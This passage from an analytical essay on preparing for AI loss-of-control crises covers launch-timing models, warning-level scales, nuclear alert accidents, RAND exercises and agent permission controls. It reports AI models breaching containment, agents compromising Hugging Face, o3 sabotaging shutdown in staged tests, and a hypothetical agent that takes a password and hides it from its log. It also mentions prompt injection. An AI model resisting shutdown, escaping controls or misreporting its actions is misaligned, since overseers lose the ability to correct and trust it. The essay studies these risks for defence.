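This comparison leaves out the possibility of launching later, when safety research has made the launch less dangerous. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall by a fixed percentage each year while people go on dying at a rate of 2.5% a year, the rate that corresponds to 40 remaining years. The best time to launch is when the risk reaches

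(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch, m₁ is the rate after a successful one, and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk. Applied to a launch that would carry a 50% risk today, the formula gives these results:

| Fall in launch risk each year | Launch once the risk is at or below | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None |
| 5% | 32% | 8.8 years |
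| 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1 year |

Very slow and very fast progress in safety research both favour an early launch, while intermediate rates justify the longest waits. If progress is very slow, many people die during the wait and the survivors face almost the same risk as before. If it is very fast, the research is soon finished, so a short wait is enough.

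The 5% row shows where the threshold comes from. Once the risk has fallen to 32%, another year of research would lower it by about 1.6 percentage points. But each person has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year and so losing a 68% chance of a very long life, which makes the expected loss from waiting about equal to the gain.

Bostrom then adjusts for people who care less about distant years, expect life after the launch to be better, and dislike gambling with the life they have. The appendix tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show that these changes often make little difference. For example, the 9.4-year wait becomes 8.4 years if people value each future year 3% less than the one before, expect life after the launch to be twice as good, and have a medium dislike of gambling. Some of the best waits are still extreme, such as 294 years when the risk starts at 95% and falls by only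 0.1% a year.

### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Bostrom splits the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until developers first have artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any intellectual task people can do. Phase 2 is a deliberate pause between having that system and deploying it widely.

During Phase 1, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. In Phase 2, they can examine the actual system, test it under restrictions and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects progress in Phase 2 to be very rapid for weeks or months, fast for about another year, and then close to the Phase 1 rate for several years. After that, he expects only slow, fundamental research to remain. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months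 to a few years. He also argues that it can make sense to hurry through Phase 1 and pause in Phase 2, when research is most productive.

The pause also gives developers time to learn how dangerous the system is. In another model, they start Phase 2 believing that a launch is equally likely to carry any of seven risks, from 1% to 99%. They test the system each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and its chance of failing the test equals its current risk. By the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers the developers' estimate to about 24%, and a failure raises it to about 64%.

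Developers who can run such tests should decide which results would justify launching and which would justify more work, rather than fix a launch date in advance. This flexibility has the option value that Arrow, Fisher and Henry described, but as Bostrom notes, that value disappears if the people in charge would launch regardless of the results.

Nobody has yet tested the assumed benefits of Phase 2 on a system of this kind. The model also places the AI catastrophe at the moment of launch, although a system can do harm while developers are still studying it. Several AI models breached containment in mid-2026. Bostrom does consider that the world may become more dangerous once such systems exist, and finds that this shortens the best pause. But if the danger comes from the system under study, developers could also restrict it further or shut it down, and the model doesn't include those options.

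A pause can also go wrong in practice. Bostrom warns that pausing too early may make people less willing to pause when it matters, and that AI development may move to less careful developers during a pause. If computing hardware keeps improving in the meantime, AI may advance suddenly when the pause ends. He is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead on extra precautions, because it ends when a competitor catches up. Such a pause may be very short, since he estimates that current leads are only a few months.

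An organisation in a crisis can use the same sequence on a smaller scale. The hospital could quickly build and connect an automatic isolation system, then test it on staged infections before allowing it to disconnect machines that patients depend on. This makes sense only if the tests are likely to be informative and the attack leaves time to run them.

### Whose lives the calculation counts

Bostrom's results are from a *person-affecting* perspective, which counts only people now alive. From this perspective, extinction is no worse than the early deaths of everyone alive today. He leaves the *impersonal* perspective, which also counts people who might exist in the future, to later work. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds.

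In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one reader rebuilt the basic model to test how much depends on this restriction, and found one wrong entry in the tables (a wait of 14.3 years that should have been about 31.4). The reader then supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, this moves the best launch date from 8 months away to 11 years away. People alive today could still expect about 1,008 years of life instead of 1,120, while the risk of extinction at launch would fall from about 19% to about 6%. This is a severe problem for using the model to justify haste, because a fairly small concern for future people is enough to overturn its conclusion.

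Bostrom told other critics in that discussion that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting stance as the correct one. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, and that it is useful to work out what each part implies. That is reasonable in philosophy, but a government or company would need to combine the parts before acting, and his paper doesn't do so.

### Objections to the calculation

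**The distribution of deaths and gains.** Bostrom says in a footnote that the probability of catastrophe can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies. A reader pointed out that the go/no-go model therefore equates a 97% chance that everyone dies with killing 97% of people for certain so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option horrifying, but anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer it to the first, because some people would survive to have descendants.

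Bostrom replied that the model shows only that life expectancy would rise under its assumptions, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models take some account of people's reluctance to gamble with their lives. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the expected results are the same. He also said that some people object to unequal outcomes even when everyone had an equal chance. The reader answered that the more careful models have the same problem at lower levels of risk. For example, the basic timing model can favour launching at a 32% risk.

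Bostrom's distinction between killing people and allowing them to die is weakest for developers, whom this calculation is meant to guide. A regulator who declines to ban a technology may only be allowing a risk, but a developer who launches a system with a 32% chance of killing everyone is imposing that risk.

The gains could also be unequal. Another reader raised the case where only billionaires receive the longer lives. If about 3,000 people lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would barely change, and the argument for accepting a large risk would fail. Bostrom concludes that the old, sick and poor have the most to gain from an early launch, but that depends on their getting the treatment.

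Another objection is that the model could justify endless delay. Suppose the best wait it gives is three years. A year later, a new calculation for the people then alive, who still have 40 years left on average, might again give three years, and so on.

The formula in Bostrom's appendix largely settles whether to launch now or wait, because it sets a level of risk at which to launch. In the row of the table where research cuts the risk by 10% a year, that level is 19%. After one year, the risk has fallen from 50% to 45%, and recalculating then gives a wait of 8.4 years instead of 9.4, so the planned launch date stays the same. It is pushed back only if research stalls or people keep lowering the risk they will accept.

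Bostrom recognises that people could keep waiting indefinitely. People often care far more about immediate harms than distant ones, like a swimmer who has resolved to enter cold water but keeps putting it off. The people in charge may also always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, if a new group takes over each time before the old one changes its mind. A decision to wait is therefore safer if it specifies the evidence that would end the wait and the date of the next review.

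**Other ways to live longer.** The surgery comparison is less persuasive if a gentler treatment may arrive. Bostrom accepts that a medical breakthrough without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. He suggests that launching in 50 years might make sense if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. But he treats this as a variation on the model and doesn't estimate how likely it is, as one reader complained in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. This omission makes the risky option look like the only one, as happens in the monitoring example when the company overlooks its supplier's coming fix.

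In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the paper as a whole because, he argues, it ignores what people want. He thinks most people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000, and that many care about what happens to humanity after they die. He also finds it shocking that the paper doesn't mention consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he considers the support of a solid majority of the world's population a reasonable condition.

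Häggström accuses Bostrom of setting up a "motte-and-bailey", which means promoting a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim is that humanity should hurry, and the modest one is that it should hurry if certain assumptions hold. Häggström fears that policymakers will remember only the bold claim.

Replying to a similar complaint from a reader, Bostrom conceded that people may well quote the paper in this way. On consent, he said that a patient normally makes the final decision about surgery, but that someone can still analyse the tradeoffs to inform that decision, whoever ought to make it. This answers the charge that the analysis is useless, but the surgery comparison still has a problem, because a heart patient accepts a risk to their own life, while a developer that launches superintelligence accepts one on behalf of billions of people, some of whom would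 refuse. Even a correct calculation of life expectancy would not give the developer the right to accept that risk for them.

### Whether early accidents are useful warnings

Waiting may also be dangerous because it limits what people learn. After the containment breaches of mid-2026, many people called for developers to delay new models and strengthen their controls. According to an argument that became known as the "control paradox", such measures reduce the danger now but increase it later.

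The argument assumes that AI models will keep improving and that nobody will soon learn how to align them reliably. If so, disasters are inevitable, and it is better for them to happen early, while models are weaker and can do less damage. One or two public disasters might also alert the world to the danger. Strong controls would make the first disaster worse by postponing it until models are more capable.

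The second part of the argument is that a company secretly using a dangerous model to speed up its AI research could end up with something far more dangerous. On this view, it would be better for the company to release the model, because the resulting disruption would at least be visible.

The argument's proponent doesn't suggest causing accidents, and calls it immoral and irresponsible to advocate lower standards of control or rushed releases. The proponent recommends more openness inside AI companies and more attention to misalignment, but also wants people to stop encouraging companies to withhold their models, and would rather see a dangerous model released than used privately. In practice, a company that followed this advice on releases would be lowering a standard of control.

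Disaster is also less certain than the argument implies. Even if alignment remains unsolved for years, control can lower the hazard rate in the meantime, which may give researchers time to make progress. A developer that releases a model could still use it for research, which would expose the public to the dangers of both. Comparing release with research use leaves out the safer option of doing neither.

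The argument depends most on the public responding well, which its author admits is a somewhat dubious premise. We can calculate the value of a warning the same way as the value of a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an early accident does 1 unit of harm, and that a later disaster would do 100 and has a 20% chance of happening. If people respond well to the accident, that chance falls to 10%, which reduces expected harm by 10 units. If they respond badly, for instance with secrecy or a military race, it rises to 30%, which increases expected harm by 10 units. The accident reduces total expected harm only if a good response is more likely than a bad one by over 10 percentage points. If people mostly ignore the accident, it does its 1 unit of harm without reducing the later risk.

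Both results have occurred before. In 1937, a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide, made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people in the United States. The next year, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. The cause of the deaths was easy to identify, and a bill to strengthen drug regulation had been under discussion for years. But before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the seals in its booster rockets, and managers came to treat the damage as tolerable because the earlier flights had returned safely.

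The breaches of 2026 are themselves a test of the premise. They were relatively early and did attract attention, but by the control paradox's own account, the main response was to call for the delays and tighter containment that it considers a mistake. Either those measures were a sensible lesson, in which case the paradox is wrong about control, or people drew the wrong lesson, in which case early accidents are poor teachers. (What individual developers did, including their pauses, is a separate matter.)

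Smaller accidents may not come first, either. Harm depends on what a model can reach as well as how capable it is, so a weak model connected to a hospital or a bank may do more damage than a stronger one in a laboratory. People can also learn from failures that hurt nobody. A company can publish its near misses, stage attacks on its own controls and let outsiders examine the results. If people can learn the same lesson this way as from a real accident, the accident has no added value as a warning to offset its harm.

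## Raising the state of readiness

An organisation that decides to wait can use the time to call in staff, check its backups and get countermeasures ready without giving its AI system any new permissions. But some preparations are dangerous in themselves, so the organisation needs to know which warning signs justify them.

### Which signs should trigger an alert

In February 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a scale of warning levels for AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) adapts a method that intelligence agencies use to track threats before they arrive. It lists seven kinds of behaviour to watch for. An AI system might scheme (pursue a hidden goal while appearing to comply), deceive people, manipulate them, resist shutdown or correction, take resources without authorisation, competently pursue a goal nobody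 intended, or drift away from its intended behaviour over time. The warning level depends on where people have observed these behaviours, how often, and with what result.

| Level | What people would observe |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | None of the behaviours, in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | The behaviours appear only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings about the same behaviour |
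| 3, high | Similar incidents across different deployments, two or more behaviours in one system, or incidents that grow more frequent or sophisticated |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or systems that undermine their own safety mechanisms |
| 5, emergency | Controls have failed, corrections don't work, and people suffer harm on a large scale |

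In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) about the scale, Verma explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. Level 4 is therefore too late to start preparing. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues warn that by then the systems may already be in wide use and AI may act faster than people can respond. A countermeasure for Level 4 has to be ready at Level 3, so work on it must begin even earlier.

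The same event can meet the criteria for different levels. In the July 2026 breach, AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls and worked together to compromise Hugging Face's systems, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An isolated incident would normally mean Level 2, but measurable harm is a sign of Level 4. Anyone who adopts the scale should decide beforehand which criterion takes priority.

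The scale also leaves open what to do at each level. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite four earlier systems as models, but these measure different things. For example, Britain's terrorism threat levels describe how likely an attack is, while the American military's DEFCON levels describe how ready its own forces are. The new scale describes the danger, so somebody still has to decide how much readiness each level calls for.

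*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, found no such rule. There was no clear threshold at which a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and no consensus on the best warning signs. Most warnings depend on developers' own tests and monitoring, which outsiders seldom check, and a model may behave differently in a test than in use.

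Suppose the hospital group's agent obtains an administrator password it doesn't need and leaves this out of its log. Two of the seven behaviours have now appeared in one system, which is enough for Level 3. But the group can't tell on its own whether the same thing is happening elsewhere. Somani and colleagues recommend that governments consider making AI incident reporting mandatory, which would help organisations find out.

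### Setting a threshold

An organisation can set its own threshold by comparing the harm an alert does with the harm it prevents. If an alert always does harm A, and prevents harm H when the danger is real, it is worthwhile when the probability of real danger, p, satisfies

p > A / H

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital's agent causes a serious incident in one week out of 200. A certain warning sign appears in 90% of those weeks, but also in 5% of ordinary weeks. When the sign appears, the chance of a real incident is

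(0.005 × 0.9) / (0.005 × 0.9 + 0.995 × 0.05)

or about 8%. Most alarms are false because ordinary weeks are so much more common. If a second, independent sign is equally accurate and both appear, the chance rises to about 62%.

An alert that does a tenth as much harm as it can prevent has a threshold of 10%, so the hospital should wait for the second sign. A less disruptive step, such as asking one more technician to watch the logs, might have a threshold of 2%, so one sign is enough. Both signs appear in only 81% of real incidents, so waiting for both before doing anything would miss the rest. It therefore makes sense to raise readiness in stages, starting with the safest and least disruptive steps.

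### Accidents during nuclear alerts

The harm an alert does (A) is easy to underestimate. Some of the best evidence comes from nuclear forces, which have gone on alert many times without fighting a nuclear war.

In October 1962, after discovering Soviet missiles in Cuba, the United States raised its forces to DEFCON 3, the middle of five alert levels. It then raised its nuclear bombers and long-range missiles to DEFCON 2, one step below the highest. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan documented what went wrong during this alert.

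On the night of 25 October, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure, probably a bear, that was climbing the fence, and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault caused the alarm to ring the bell ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots had heard that there would be no drills during the alert, so they believed a war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

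Two days later, an American spy plane strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and American fighters took off from Alaska to protect it. Because of the alert, the American fighters carried nuclear air-to-air missiles, and little except the pilots' discipline prevented their use.

On 28 October, operators of a radar in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. The military had hurriedly turned the radar towards Cuba to give more warning during the crisis. Someone had started a tape of a simulated attack just as a satellite came over the horizon, and the operators mistook the combination for a launch. They learned of their mistake when the expected time of impact passed without an explosion. Two signs that seem to confirm each other can therefore mislead people who are expecting an attack.

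The second alert came in October 1973, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that the Soviet Union might send troops to the region on its own, and the United States went to DEFCON 3. At Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan, mechanics repairing one alarm accidentally set off the alarms across the base. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the duty officer realised the mistake.

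False alarms also happen in peacetime, but an alert makes them more dangerous because weapons are closer to use and people have less time to check. It also rules out innocent explanations for an alarm, as the ban on drills did at Volk Field. Sagan drew on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are unavoidable in systems that leave little time to intervene and whose parts interact in unexpected ways. An alert makes both problems worse by connecting people and equipment in unfamiliar ways and cutting the time between a signal and a response.

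None of these incidents caused a nuclear explosion, and the safeguards may be part of the reason. The officer at Volk Field, for example, stopped the planes. There are too few near misses to estimate how likely an alert was to start a war, and Sagan doesn't claim a precise figure. But they show that an estimate of A should include errors caused by the alert itself.

In the hospital group, a few staff might start isolating machines by hand while the agent is doing the same. If the agent treats the unexpected disconnections as part of the attack, it may isolate even more machines. The alert would then create a problem that neither the staff nor the agent would have caused alone.

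### The always/never dilemma

The political scientist Peter Feaver described the *always/never dilemma* in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when they give the order and never to work otherwise, but measures that serve one aim often weaken the other. A coded lock makes unauthorised use harder, but the weapon may be useless if an attack cuts off the people who hold the code. Letting commanders fire without a further order solves that problem but makes a mistaken launch more likely.

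Raising readiness usually favours making sure weapons always work when ordered over making sure they are never used by accident or without authorisation. At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, for example, Sagan found that crews rushed the first Minuteman missiles into service in October 1962 before the second launch control centre was ready. The normal safeguard against an unauthorised launch depended on having two centres, so the crews bypassed it.

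An emergency shutdown for AI involves the same conflict. Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine won't stop them. Companies are therefore testing layers of defences that detect suspicious behaviour, stop agents and shut down the resources they need. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". A shutdown that doesn't wait for a person is more likely to happen in time, but also more likely to happen by mistake.

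A mistaken shutdown can also cause harm. The safe default for a nuclear weapon is usually obvious, because an unused weapon does no damage. But if the hospital's shutdown system stops the agent during a ransomware attack, the infection spreads unchecked. The hospital has to decide for each function whether stopping or continuing is the safer default, and the answer may change during an attack.

### Raising a shared risk to make a rival back down

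Governments sometimes raise readiness to put pressure on a rival as well as to protect themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling explained the logic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966). A threat to start a nuclear war deliberately is hard to believe, because the government making it would probably be destroyed too. But a government can take a step that creates some chance of a war neither side chooses. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance.

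He compared it to two people chained together at the edge of a cliff, where whoever gives in first loses a prize to the other. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge, where both might slip, and the other may give in to end the danger.

Suppose a rival would lose C by giving in and D in a disaster. Even if it expects to win by holding out, it does better to give in once the chance of disaster exceeds C / D. If C is 5 and D is 100, that threshold is 5%. The side raising the risk faces the same chance of disaster, so the advantage goes to whichever side has more at stake in the dispute or less to lose in a disaster. Both sides may also misjudge how quickly the risk is rising and end up in a disaster before either gives in.

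The historical evidence for this argument is mixed. The Soviet Union withdrew its missiles from Cuba in 1962, but the United States had also promised not to invade and had secretly agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey. In 1973, the Soviet Union sent no troops, but Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein, who interviewed former Soviet officials for *We All Lost the Cold War* (1994), concluded that Brezhnev had not intended to send any. If they are right, the United States accepted the risk of the alert to prevent a deployment that would not have happened anyway.

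The argument is much weaker when the opponent is an AI system. An AI system with an ordinary fault isn't bargaining, so no threat can persuade it to stop. A system that pursues its own goals might understand the threat, but the threat would work only if the system had enough to lose. If it has copies in several countries, a disaster that does 100 units of harm to people might do only 2 to the system. If giving in would do it 5 units of harm, it would prefer even certain disaster, so no increase in risk will make it give in.

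There is some evidence that AI models resist shutdown, which might suggest they have something to lose. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe experiments in which Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, warned models that it might shut them down mid-task. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. Clearer instructions reduced sabotage but did not eliminate it for every model. These results come from staged tests and don't show that the models feared anything. If anything, they count against using a threat, because a model that acts this way might respond to a higher alert by disabling the controls sooner.

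For an alert to deter an AI system, the system must also be able to give in, and people must be able to tell that it has. One copy may stop while others continue, and people can't easily distinguish a system that has surrendered from one that is hiding. Unless they can solve these problems, they should judge an alert only by what it physically prevents and not count any deterrent effect.

Schelling's argument still applies to people and governments involved in the crisis. An alert might deter a state that would otherwise exploit the confusion. But that state might also take the alert as preparation for an attack, just when its help is needed to contain the AI.

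### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND explored that conflict in an exercise about a large cyberattack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions that began in spring 2025, each with a different group. Participants played the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Each session lasted two hours, required no preparation and had two turns.

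In the first turn, an attack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks are happening worldwide, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread through computer systems around the world and begun taking over factories. Their motives are unknown, and they don't communicate.

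The responses in the first turn depended on whom participants blamed. If China was responsible, they saw the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that might include China. If an AI agent had escaped control, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. Participants considered these responses mutually exclusive, because a government that has just mobilised against China will struggle to get its cooperation.

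Participants therefore wanted faster ways to trace an attack and to tell accidents from deliberate attacks. They also looked for "no-regret" responses that would help no matter who was responsible. These included strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

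The "no-regret" label is too strong for some of these steps. A plan to disable robots has little downside if nobody uses it, but isolating a healthy data centre could cut off a hospital whose records are stored there. Isolating the data centre is still much easier to reverse than a military mobilisation, so it can make sense before anyone knows who is responsible.

By contrast, participants said they would favour more aggressive and disruptive responses if they didn't know whether more attacks were coming. This is reasonable if another attack is likely and the response would stop it. But people under attack tend to overestimate both the chance of another attack and the chance that their response would stop it, and a military response against the wrong country might be irreversible.

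Participants in all four sessions of the exercise wanted to shut down vulnerable machines, but didn't know which were most at risk or whether a coordinated shutdown was possible. Private companies own many of these machines, and foreign manufacturers made some of them. Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into such machines. In the two sessions that discussed the public's role, participants couldn't agree on whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves, since they might also destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

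These findings have limits. About two thirds of the 50 participants were analysts, and the rest were current or former officials. Smith and colleagues made small changes to the scenario between sessions and identified the main issues from notes. The exercise is better evidence of the questions officials would ask than of the decisions they would make. It also resolved the uncertainty within a week, whereas a real investigation might take months or never reach a firm conclusion.

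### Countermeasures of last resort

By the second turn, participants wanted to attack the AI agents but weren't sure how. RAND's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three possible countermeasures. It considers only an AI that has spread or is likely to spread worldwide and poses an imminent, catastrophic threat. Vermeer chose countermeasures that might work globally and that the United States might be able to use quickly without other countries' help.

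The United States could detonate nuclear weapons high above the Earth to create an electromagnetic pulse and damage the electronics and power supplies that the AI needs. At full strength, the pulse would induce about 500 volts in an antenna one centimetre long, enough to destroy small components. But a windowless building with metal walls would weaken the pulse tenfold, and large data centres may offer similar protection.

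One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer roughly estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The pulses could cripple power grids and the computers that people would need to fight the AI. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that all the conditions for success could be met, and suggests cutting power to particular data centres or regions where the targets are known.

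**Shutting down the Internet** would make it harder for the AI to copy itself and coordinate its copies. One method is for the largest network companies to withdraw the routes that direct traffic between networks. This would stop most of that traffic, but the government would need to control nearly all of these companies, many of which are outside the United States.

Another method is to disable the 13 root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. American organisations run most of these servers. Saved copies of the addresses would keep much of the system working for about a day, and an AI that already had the numerical addresses might not need the system.

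Physically disconnecting the Internet would be harder still, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the busiest 10 to 20 exchanges and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but satellites and private connections would remain. Any of these methods would also disrupt banking, emergency services and industry, and none would remove the AI from computers it already occupied. People would have to remove it without the Internet to coordinate the work.

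Vermeer describes two speculative types of AI system that could counter a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the rogue AI needs. "Hunter/killer AI" would find the rogue AI and delete it. These could do less damage than the other countermeasures, and their operators could give them whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal its computing power.

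Hunter/killer AI and digital vermin would both need to break into computers and survive there. Digital vermin would also need to modify itself to keep up with the rogue AI, so people might lose control of it. A kill switch would help, but the rogue AI might use it. Tighter restrictions on hunter/killer AI could make it too weak to win. This is a severe form of the always/never dilemma, because the qualities that make these weapons effective also make them hard to stop.

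Vermeer suggests combining the countermeasures, for example by using hunter/killer AI first, then restricting the Internet, and keeping the pulse as a last resort. The order matters because an Internet shutdown could prevent hunter/killer AI from reaching infected computers, and a pulse could destroy the data centres it runs on. Vermeer concludes that none of the existing options is likely to be reliable, so governments should focus on prevention and on agreeing in advance how to act together.

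### What is safe to keep ready

A countermeasure can be useful in a crisis but too dangerous to keep ready all the time. While it is ready, it creates state risk, because someone could trigger it by mistake, steal it, or see it as a threat.

Keeping a countermeasure ready is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more harm each year than its accidents cause. Unlike in the break-even test, the length of the period doesn't matter, because both amounts grow with time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hospital has a switch that disconnects its whole network. A false alarm triggers it once every five years and causes 10 hours of outages, or 2 hours a year. A real attack comes once every ten years, and the switch then prevents 100 hours of outages, or 10 hours a year. The switch is worth having, but it would not be if false alarms came twice a year, because they would cause 20 hours of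 outages a year.

The preparations in the RAND studies and the hospital example range from nearly harmless to extremely dangerous:

| Preparation | Danger while it stands ready |
|---|---|
| Contact lists, agreed authority, an inventory of machines | Very low, though the lists go out of date and a thief could use them |
| Backups kept offline, paper procedures, spare communications | Low, if staff protect and test them |
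| A direct line to a rival government | Low, though either side may misread a message |
| Emergency accounts with access to every system | High if an attacker steals the password |
| Remote shutdown switches in vehicles, robots or power systems | High, because an attacker or AI could trigger or block many at once |
| A central means of shutting down the Internet | Very high, because one error or theft could affect whole countries |
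| Working digital vermin or hunter/killer AI | Very high, because it could escape or be copied |
| Nuclear weapons on alert to produce a pulse | Very high, because of accidents and possible retaliation |

The safest preparations mostly help people endure or understand an attack, while the most dangerous are ways to strike back or shut things down. The safer ones also help against more kinds of threat. Offline backups, for example, are useful whether the attacker is a criminal, a state or an AI system. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, similarly recommend that the United States make AI infrastructure more resilient and keep its long-term options open, whatever course AI development takes.

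Even safe preparations need practice, and practice can cause false alarms, as the simulation tape did in 1962. Staff should rehearse on equipment that can't send signals to the live system, and everyone who might see a simulated warning should know about the exercise.

An organisation can keep the parts of its more dangerous countermeasures separate and assemble them only after a warning. The hospital might lock the password for its emergency account in a safe and require two people to open it. This works only if the warning comes early enough. A ten-minute delay to open the safe may be acceptable if an intruder is still exploring the network, but ransomware that reaches a new machine every three minutes would infect about three more machines in that time.

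The United States made a similar change to its nuclear forces. During the 1960s, it kept some bombers in the air around the clock with hydrogen bombs on board, so that a surprise attack couldn't destroy them all on the ground. One of these bombers collided with a refuelling plane over Palomares, Spain, in 1966, and another crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968. Neither accident caused a nuclear explosion, but both scattered radioactive material.

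The bomber that crashed near Thule had been watching an early-warning radar station so that its crew could tell commanders whether an attack had destroyed the station or its communications had merely failed. Sagan points out that if the plane had hit the station, the accident might have looked like the attack it was meant to detect. After the crash, the United States ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons but kept bombers ready on the ground. It could accept the slower response because it also had missiles in silos and submarines that were likely to survive a first strike.

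A government could likewise develop the parts of a hunter/killer AI on isolated computers but leave out its ability to spread. That would reduce the risk of escape. But engineers would then have to add that ability during a crisis, with little time to test it and perhaps with the rogue AI already inside their network.

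## Choosing which permissions to raise

An AI agent holds many permissions, and an organisation in a crisis rarely needs to raise all of them. Letting a hospital's agent disconnect an office laptop without asking adds much less risk than letting it erase a server. If the organisation has graded these actions by risk beforehand, people under pressure can raise only the permissions they need.

### Grading actions by effect and setting

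In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, Podala Narasimha (2026) grades the permissions of agents that manage Kubernetes, a common system for running software across many computers, into four levels. Observing means reading logs and measurements. Proposing means drafting a change that takes effect only if a person accepts it. Acting means changing the running system directly, and destroying means deleting part of it. The rule for each level depends on whether the agent is working in development (where engineers write software), staging (where they rehearse a release) or production (where customers rely on the result).

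| Action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews the draft |
| Act | Automatic | Notify | Approval |
| Destroy | Approval | Approval | Denied |

The rules get stricter down the table, as actions become harder to undo, and from left to right, as more people depend on the system. "Notify" means that the agent takes the action and tells someone.

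The agent can observe automatically everywhere because observing changes nothing, but observing still has dangers. The agent might leak what it reads, so Podala Narasimha keeps passwords out of its view. It might also obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a log or a support ticket (*prompt injection*). Podala Narasimha therefore assumes that an attacker may already control the agent, and uses software outside the agent to enforce the rules.

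An action's details matter as much as its type. An agent with permission to change how many copies of a program are running could shut the program down by setting the number to zero. The rules check the number as well as the command, and a second check inside Kubernetes blocks the change even if the agent bypasses the first. A "circuit breaker" stops the agent after repeated refusals or failed repairs, or when a change doesn't help with the problem that prompted it.

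Podala Narasimha reports no measurements of how well any part of the scheme works, so it is still a proposal. It also provides no way to judge whether a permitted action is wise. For example, the rules may allow a program to be restarted when it shouldn't be.

### Approving one exact action

Where the table requires approval, what the approval covers matters a lot. In Podala Narasimha's example, a payment service starts producing errors and the agent proposes restarting it. The system holds the request and shows an engineer the exact command, a preview of the change, the reason for it and who requested it. If the engineer approves, the system ties the approval to a *hash*, a short code calculated from the command and its details. The approval expires, and the agent can't use it for another action because any change to the details produces a different hash.

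In the hospital, permission to disconnect one machine would then not cover the machine beside it. The expiry matters because a nurse may need a computer to check a dose half an hour after the approver saw it idle.

An approval can also go out of date before it expires. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, numbers each version of an agent's authority and stamps every approval with the current number. In one example, a trading agent gets approval for an order under version 41. While the order waits in a queue, the system cuts the agent's trading limit because of new evidence, which creates version 42. The system then rejects the order when its turn comes because its approval has the old number. The hospital could use the same method to cancel any isolation still waiting when staff lower the agent's permissions. Shajari has tested the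 design only in simulated trading.

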